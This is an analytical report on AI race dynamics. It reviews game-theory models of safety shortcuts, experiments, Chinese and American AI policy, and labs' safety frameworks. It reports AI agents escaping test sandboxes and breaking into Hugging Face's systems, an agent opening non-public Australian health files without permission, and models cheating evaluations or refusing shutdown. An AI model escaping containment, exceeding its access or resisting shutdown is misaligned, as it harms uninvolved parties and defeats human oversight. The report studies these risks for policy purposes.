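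In this model, a shortcut multiplies any developer's odds of winning by the same factor, about 3.3 in the example. The table applies that factor to developers in other positions, assuming that the loser gets nothing and the rival is careful.

| Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it skips safety work | Skipping pays if a catastrophe costs less than |
|--|--|--|
| 80% | 93% | it never pays |
| 50% | 77% | 1.3 times the prize |
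| 20% | 45% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 15% | 3.4 times |

Taking the risk would raise the leader's chance of winning by 13 percentage points, but it would also bring a 15% chance of spoiling a win the leader would probably have had anyway. The follower has much less to lose because it was unlikely to win in the first place.

The leader may skip safety work once the follower does, because the follower's shortcut cuts the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 55%. Skipping is then the leader's better choice if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of the prize. If the harm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the prize, the leader stays careful while the follower gambles, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 2.7 times, both are careful.

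Two evenly matched countries behave differently. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.3 times the value of the prize, both race. If it is between 1.3 and about 5.4 times, each does best to do what the other does, so whether they race depends on whether they trust each other. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive in this model, because a country can't be confident that it would win by sprinting.

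Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but the conclusion that countries may soon prefer a pause depends on how bad their governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues infer growing concern from open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes, mostly in Western countries.

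### How a close follower makes the leader careless

In the earliest of these models, a follower can make the race dangerous without winning it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that succeeds gets 1, and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

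Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.5 accepts a 25% chance of disaster and a team with 0.5 accepts 75%. But the stronger team still wins, so a weak team's low safety does harm only when its rival is even weaker.

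If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on how far ahead it is. At an enmity of 1, the leader takes as much care as it can while still staying ahead of a rival that takes no precautions. A leader that is 0.2 ahead sets its safety at 0.2 and runs an 80% chance of disaster, while one that is more than 1 ahead takes no risk.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when the maximum capability is 2:

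| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer in every case where there was any risk, and here more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to cut safety that an ignorant team lacks. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another, so it isn't an easy remedy.

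The model leaves out one strong reason for caution. With an enmity of 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing, so a team that expects to lose has nothing to fear from one. Roussel and colleagues assume that a disaster can be much worse than defeat, so the countries in their model sometimes choose to be careful even when they are behind.

### When both sides would rather be careful

Rivals can also end up in a dangerous race when neither is behind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two equal countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one comes first with a probability *x* of less than one half. Both countries pay an expected cost *c* if either of them accelerates. Accelerating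 against a careful rival pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose the prize is 1, the second country gets nothing, and a careful country has a 20% chance of winning against a hasty one. The left side is then 0.3. If the expected harm is below 0.3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If it is higher, both can stay careful as long as each expects the other to. If the second country gets 0.8 instead of nothing, the threshold falls to 0.06, so even a fairly small danger is enough to make caution stable.

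In this model, a country that believes its rival has already accelerated always accelerates too, because the danger is the same whether one country hurries or both do. That assumption is doubtful, since a second careless developer would probably add some danger.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gets a simpler result by assuming that countries either build superintelligence or don't build it at all. If doom would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, both sides can agree not to build whenever the chance of doom is above 1 / (1 + *k*). If doom would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on who is ahead or how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses the race if both sides really stop. In the worked example, by contrast, the follower is tempted to gamble because the careful rival keeps working and usually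 wins. Katzke and Futerman also see the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

How much trust two developers need depends on the payoffs. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- Each developer is confident that the other will be careful.
- Both gain a lot if both are careful.
- A careful developer loses little if the other turns out to be careless.
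- A careless developer gains little from the other's caution.
- Both lose a lot if both are careless.

Suppose two careful developers get 3 each and two careless ones get 1 each. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A developer should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If a careful developer with a careless rival still gets 0.5, any chance above one third is enough. A smaller first-mover advantage also lowers the chance needed, because it limits both what a careful loser gives up and what a careless winner gains.

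### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than calculate the best strategy. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move so as not to fall further behind. Developers who skip precautions move faster and avoid their cost, but a setback may wipe out everything they have earned, and it becomes more likely the more often they skip them.

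When the race is short and the final prize is large, the result depends on how much faster unsafe development is. Call the speed-up *s* and the setback risk for a developer that is always unsafe *p*. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If shortcuts make development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

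- Below 33%, taking risks is best for the developers as a group, and they do it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more by being safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.
- Above 78%, they are safe without any regulation.

The first threshold is easy to check. If all developers work 1.5 times as fast, they win prizes 1.5 times as often, so they can lose a third of those prizes and be no worse off.

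In the main version, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, which is a poor description of an AI catastrophe. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when all the racers share the setback. But they still measure only the developers' welfare, so their results don't show that the public should accept a 30% risk.

In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, and safe and conditional developers usually do better than unsafe ones. Abraham and colleagues find something similar when the countries in their model choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat keeps both careful if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and two careful countries earn more from ordinary progress than two hasty ones.

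Forecasts that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027 could therefore make developers less careful, whether or not they are right. Tan describes the same pressure as an investment puzzle in *The Suicide Region*. Under standard theory, investors facing extreme uncertainty should wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan argues that they are doing so because each fears the other will move first.

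### What the models assume

All these models assume that safety work slows a developer down. Some of it surely does, such as months of testing before a release, but work that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful. In the worked example, the shortcut can be worth taking only if it raises the follower's chance of winning from 20% to at least 24%. If skipping a particular kind of safety work saves only a few days, even a desperate follower should probably do the work.

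Most of the models also assume a single finish line. In a perpetual race, which Askell and colleagues think is possible, a developer that comes second this year can try again next year, so losing matters less. In 2026, Chinese developers usually matched American models within months, which fits a perpetual race better than one with a single winner. The follower's share would then be closer to 0.8 than to 0. Recursive self-improvement could change that, which is one reason the belief that a lead will compound is dangerous. But a race that continues also gives the loser more chances to cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave this out because their modeled race ends when one country succeeds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, which is more realistic than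 a single choice.

A country is also made up of many players. Roussel and colleagues mention American elections, which can lead a government to prefer a quick success to a sensible long-term policy. Competition within each country may matter even more. On Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, a leader's closest rival puts the most pressure on it to be careless. For an American laboratory, that rival is usually another American one, so a large national lead over China wouldn't remove this pressure. Even when Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic's closest rival was OpenAI.

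More competitors can also lead companies to accept more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

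Finally, a developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, and some Chinese engineers think the danger is distant partly because their models are behind. If the follower in the worked example believes the risk is 5% rather than 15%, the shortcut seems worth taking unless the harm from a catastrophe would be more than ten times the value of the prize. The engineers may be right that a weaker model is less dangerous, but a follower that keeps the same habits as its models improve will at some point underestimate the danger.

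### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make products safer. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain from reaching the market early. They find it most plausible that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive for the company responsible. Suppose customers in the worked example would pay only half as much for a model whose developer had skipped safety work. The shortcut would then be worth at most 0.45 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.19, which is less than the 0.20 from being careful, so the follower would be careful even if it didn't mind causing a catastrophe.

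The economics of product safety partly supports this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research in which companies that sell similar products compete for customers by being safer, sometimes spending more on safety than is worthwhile. AI models are fairly similar products, and many businesses seem to stay with OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they trust those companies.

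Other effects of competition work against safety. Customers can't reward safety they can't see, and even developers find it hard to measure how safe a large AI model is. Safety research is mostly a fixed cost, so a company that shares the market with many others has fewer sales to spread it over. The wish to protect a good reputation also does less to keep companies careful as the number of companies grows. Trout finds the evidence mixed overall.

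The argument is weakest for the accidents that worry safety researchers most, because the victims may not be customers. An AI model that escapes during testing and attacks other companies' computers may harm people who never bought anything from its developer. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Courts can make the developer pay, but only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost many times that amount. A small company that is behind also has less money and reputation to lose than the leader.

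Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, because an insurer could charge careless developers higher premiums long before anything went wrong. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it has a financial interest in the proposal.

### Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested these models on human players. In economists' many experiments on contests in general, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, but the results vary with the rules and the players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race much like the one in Han's earlier model.

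Of the 471 people recruited online, 338 entered the main analysis. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

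Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance: that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that those who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task would take more risk in the race. Neither prediction held. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% both made unsafe choices about 56% of the time, and people who preferred riskier gambles didn't take more risk in the race. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing early results, and it made unsafe choices 64% of the time.

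Players in the experiment responded hardly any differently to a 90% risk than to a 60% risk, although in theory the difference should have mattered. In the researchers' model of the experiment, starting with an unsafe choice is an equilibrium at 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium is to start safe and copy the other player.

A player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This was the clearest result, and it fits the conditional developers in Han's simulation.

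The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. But this effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. Players' positions also depended on their own earlier choices instead of being assigned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits of the people who fell behind.

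The experiment also leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. The participants had a few pounds at stake, and their average age was 28. Ministers and heads of laboratories might be more careful with larger stakes, or less careful if they think their country's survival depends on winning.

Simulation games can be more realistic but are harder to learn from. In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, four or more players or teams represent governments and technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, in a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. The facilitators have seen many people make these decisions under pressure, but their recollections can't show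 how much more risk players take because they are behind.

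## What developers and governments have done about safety under competition

In both China and the United States, people who build or regulate AI often cite competition as a reason to go faster or regulate less. It is harder to establish whether competition changed what they did, because companies and governments usually had other reasons too, and harder still to show that anyone was harmed as a result. The race models predict that a developer far behind will take more risks than the leader. Some Chinese executives do argue for speed, but China also has stricter AI rules than the US federal government, and American companies have held back models while rivals were close behind.

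### Speeding up to feel the risks

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in Shanghai that American developers might see kinds of AI risk that Chinese developers can't. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, and that China had to balance development against risk, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Huawei is China's main supplier of AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers trained larger models. Xu said the same day that Huawei couldn't make enough AI equipment to meet existing demand, so the gain wouldn't be immediate.

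Xu's argument has some merit. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its testers until they have one that can, and a laboratory with weak models may prepare for the wrong dangers. But a developer that waits until it feels a danger will start preparing late. A developer that is behind can also learn from the leader's accidents, just as it learns from the leader's research, and this late-mover advantage in safety takes little effort to gain. That same week, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models.

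CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. American models had done this over the summer.

Xu's premise was also partly out of date, because at least two leading Chinese laboratories had some evidence of the risks Xu thought they couldn't perceive. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing software) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek researchers, including the company's chief executive, had warned in a paper that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to a Bloomberg column in Mint.

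Some engineers at Chinese laboratories share Xu's view that catastrophe is a problem for those ahead. In Mint, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gives two explanations: AI is more advanced in the United States, so people there may see more dangerous things, and Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating how their work affects society. If weaker models are the main reason, faster progress will eventually give Chinese researchers evidence of the danger, but if the main reason is that they aren't looking for it, they may miss it even after their models become dangerous.

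### Zhipu's Touch High project

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, has promised to work on both safety and AI that trains itself. Its founder, Tang Jie, announced the "Touch High" project on 11 July 2026 in a letter to staff, which 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) prints in full. Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of quick profits for two years. The project would also cover tasks that take weeks or years and large groups of autonomous agents.

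To build AI that trains itself, Zhipu plans to have AI systems produce new training data by competing with one another. It also plans to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that progress no longer depends on the speed of human engineers. Tang wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models. He ended with the line "Anything short of the summit is failure," as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

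Tang also wrote that he most wanted to emphasise safety. He said Zhipu would build ethical rules and laws into its models from the start instead of adding safety patches afterwards, and would spend heavily on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its decisions. He pointed out that foreign companies had held back their most advanced models because of the risks, and concluded that work on superintelligence and on aligning it had to advance together.

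The letter puts the interpretability budget on the scale of ten billion but doesn't name a currency. Mint reports it as billions of dollars. If Tang meant yuan, the budget would be about $1.5 billion, nearly as much as Zhipu's annual recurring revenue in August.

In September Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is roughly $3 billion. CNA gives no figure for safety, which could receive some of the other 40%.

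Money alone wouldn't make the promise credible. Tang's letter doesn't commit Zhipu to delaying a model if the safety research isn't ready. The plan for self-modifying AI relies on a secure sandbox, and both American and Chinese models got out of sandboxes in 2026. Zhipu also released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell it, so the company can't withdraw the model if it later finds a problem.

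Tang argues that openness is itself a safety measure because it lets many people inspect the model. A recent example supports his view. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Other Chinese researchers are thinking about self-improvement and its dangers. On the day Xu spoke, a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement, without a timetable. In the first stage, an AI system makes improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last it keeps refining the methods used to improve it. The group wanted developers to check each update in a verified test environment before using it.

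### Which Chinese rules are binding

China's broadest official document on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not a law. The standards committee TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version offers recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the previous version "not a binding regulatory document" but a possible preview of standards and regulations.

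The new version of the framework covers agents in much more detail. A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the framework's advice to personnel management. An organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. The framework also covers models that cheat in evaluations or refuse to shut down, and it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control.

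The committee also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies, so by that reasoning, catching up in chips is a safety measure.

Other Chinese measures have more force, or will have:

| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|--|--|--|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | In effect since August 2023 | Binding |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI services | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended national standard |
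| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy with duties for developers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance |
| Safety standard for AI agents | In draft in September 2026 | Mandatory once in effect |

China's Interim Measures require algorithm filings, security assessments and respect for "core socialist values" (Abiri, 2025). They apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can use a model in its own research without meeting these requirements. This gap will matter more if AI starts to do much of the research that produces its successors, because the most capable models may then work inside laboratories for months before anyone else sees them.

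The basic safety requirements in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) add technical detail. The document's code, GB/T, marks it as a recommended standard.

The May 2026 policy deals more directly with loss of control. Three government bodies, including the internet regulator and the economic planning agency, named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The text of the mandatory standard for agents isn't final, so it is not yet clear how much it will demand. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

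China has accepted delay even when it was behind. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while regulators finished the Interim Measures, although ChatGPT was already on the market. But regulators also weakened the draft rules, dropping a requirement for every service to get a licence in advance and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. Abiri cites scholars who attribute such changes to the race with the United States, but acknowledges that Beijing deliberates in secret and outsiders have to infer its motives.

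The 2023 delay is weak evidence that China would slow down to prevent a catastrophe, because those rules dealt largely with political and other harmful content. In July 2026 Alvin Graylin still found Chinese regulators focused mainly on controlling information. Company labs treated safety as obeying rules they already found burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

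Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and contributed to the same report (Graylin and colleagues), saw a major change in Chinese thinking. He described a growing network of institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. His impression and Graylin's could both be accurate, since Graylin wrote mostly about companies and regulators, and Triolo mostly about research institutes.

The institutes have limited power over the companies. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a system that tests models on hundreds of benchmarks, and Triolo thinks the laboratory may be China's most capable tester. But it also builds its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to another developer's model before release. China has also not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

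Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. But the people making this argument also want the chips, and Graylin gives no example of a laboratory skipping a test.

### What the laboratories publish

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks outside experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but xAI and Meta, which are American, also got a D. The leading companies may do more because they see more dangerous behaviour, have more money or attract more scrutiny.

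The grades depend heavily on what companies make public, so a company that tests its models privately will look worse than it is. The grades also predate Touch High and most of the new Chinese rules on agents.

Even leading developers disclose safety information unevenly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety assessment disclosed that the model could find unknown software flaws without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also tightened the model's isolation and monitoring, according to Xinhua's roundup of September's AI news. But that month Australia's government complained that OpenAI had only just told it about a June incident in which one of the company's agents entered a national health insurance portal without permission and opened non-public files.

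Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, which partly makes up for how little Chinese developers publish. But they can usually test it only after release, when anyone who wants to misuse it can download it too.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks, in which they set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before releasing a model that has them. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written competition into these documents:

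- OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer.
- Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Its reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.
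- Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic separated the safety measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also dropped its earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short.

Such exceptions have a reasonable basis, because keeping a model off the market protects few people if criminals can already download a similar one that writes working cyberattacks. A Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, could raise the question of whether an exception applies.

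But one careless developer could then lower standards across the industry. Suppose it releases a model with almost no safeguards, and each of its rivals relaxes its own safeguards while staying slightly more protective than the company below it. Each rival could still truthfully claim to be more careful than another company, even though it is less careful than before. A second dangerous model also adds some risk of its own, especially if the danger is an accident during its developer's own testing.

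The clauses show that these companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that OpenAI or Google DeepMind ever relaxed one because of a rival. Anthropic's revision is stronger evidence because the company withdrew a commitment, although it could have had several reasons for doing so.

### China in American arguments against regulation

In September 2026 a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. He replied that hurried regulation would lose the race to China. According to CBS News, Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". President Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

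Johnson's argument depends on how much regulation would slow American companies, which people can try to measure. Trump denied that the danger was real. Cruz was willing to assume it was, but his preference makes sense only if the robots obey their owners, since a machine that nobody controls is no safer for Americans if an American company built it.

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks American officials are aware of the risks, but she told CBS News that when they think about AI and China, their "number one concern is technological competition".

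American companies have cited foreign competition in arguing against state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the federal government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that state AI laws could weaken the country's economy and security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, also citing global competition.

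In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies signed a White House agreement to maintain internal controls over their frontier models. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company would show that it follows Altman's principle only by keeping to the agreement when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

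The Bloomberg column in Mint argues that China is a poor excuse for American inaction because its own AI rules are burdensome. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out under China's 2023 rules. This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and stay close to the frontier, but nobody knows how much faster, if at all, those companies would have moved without the rules. Rules about political content may also slow a developer less than months of testing for dangerous abilities would.

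### Whether a short lead can repay lost safeguards

Abiri uses the phrase "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off AI safety rules until it has won the race. Abiri argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of hasty development.

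Those who doubt that a lead can last argue that knowledge spreads too fast. On the Arena website, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. Researchers often change employers, and 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Abiri concludes that a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

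The Arena figures support this only weakly, because percentages mean little on its scale and February 2025 was close to China's best moment. Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month lag since 2023 is better evidence.

But even a small lead can last for years, so a defender of the Regulation Sacrifice can reply that the United States has had the benefits of being ahead for more than three years. The case for dropping its safeguards, however, depends on how much doing so would extend the lead.

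Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each test their models for two months before release, and the Chinese developer, working independently, releases an equivalent model seven months after the American one. If the American company stops testing, its lead grows to nine months. If the Chinese company then stops too, the lead returns to seven months and neither company tests its models. Abiri calls this outcome mutually assured deregulation.

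The American company gains even less from releasing early if its Chinese rival learns mainly from released models. If a model comes out two months earlier, the rival can start distilling it two months earlier, so the Chinese version also arrives sooner and the lead hardly changes.

Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as the chance to secure critical infrastructure. Mythos Preview provided something close to that within months, since Anthropic's partners used it to repair critical software. The lead was valuable in this case because Anthropic kept the model from the public as a safeguard, which gave its partners time to make the repairs. If Anthropic had rushed to sell it to everyone, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders.

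Abiri is less convincing on whether safety rules slow developers. Abiri cites studies of environmental regulation, which generally find small effects on competitiveness and sometimes find that rules encourage invention. But a car maker can spread the cost of cleaner engines over many years of sales. An AI model may be out of date within months, so a two-month test would take up a large part of its commercial life.

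Congress could restore a lost reporting requirement later, so people who favour speed can also argue that a country can win first and regulate afterwards. That argument doesn't work for open weights that people have already downloaded, or for an AI system that has escaped human control.

The most serious objection to Abiri's argument is that a lead could compound if AI systems do AI research. The past speed of catching up would then be a poor guide to the future, and a few extra months could matter a great deal. The same rapid progress would also leave less time to notice that a system was misbehaving, so safeguards would matter more too.

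### Changed decisions and harm

Competition seems to have influenced some decisions. When Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he said its "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership, though a new president from the other party might have repealed it anyway. The evidence is stronger for China, whose government pressed domestic companies to match Mythos after Anthropic announced it. That timing is hard to explain without the rivalry. But this was a decision to build faster, and it isn't clear that any company cut its safety work in response.

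Other decisions went against the pressure to hurry. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model failed the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to security researchers. In the race models, a company near the front has more to lose from an accident, which may be one reason for such decisions. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in, and that may explain the cancellation as well as its safety policy does.

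Connecting competition to actual harm is much harder. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of them opened private files in Australia, but a developer can build a test environment that agents can escape through inexperience or bad luck as well as haste. To attribute an incident to competition, an investigator would have to find that the company skipped or shortened a check to keep up with a rival, and that the full check would have caught the fault. Researchers could also compare how long companies test models just after a competitor releases a better one with how long they test at other times.

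Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved American models, which doesn't fit the idea that the developers that are behind are the dangerous ones. More capable models may be better at escaping. American companies have also disclosed some of their own incidents, whereas outside researchers reported Kimi K3's escape, and Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. A count of incidents would therefore partly reflect which companies are willing to disclose them.

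## Whether a country that is behind would agree to slow down

If fear of a rival makes developers hurry, the rivals could in principle agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan that included such an agreement, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed its call for slower progress. Chinese researchers and officials mostly reacted with suspicion. Some asked why China should slow down just as it was catching up, and why Americans should write the rules.

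### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking large numbers of computers. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

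His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei argues that in the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

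If American companies were seven months ahead, Epoch AI's long-run average, and halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the two countries would draw level after 14 months. The Americans would have gained seven months for safety work. A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than the lead it gives up. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

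NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei asked Washington to widen the lead by stopping the sale of advanced chips to China, acting against smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists controls on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. Amodei expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, but he feared that a dangerous group of agents could emerge within 6 to 12 months.

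Amodei gave two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese developers might take alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and if they succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the military danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption that it would obey the Chinese government.

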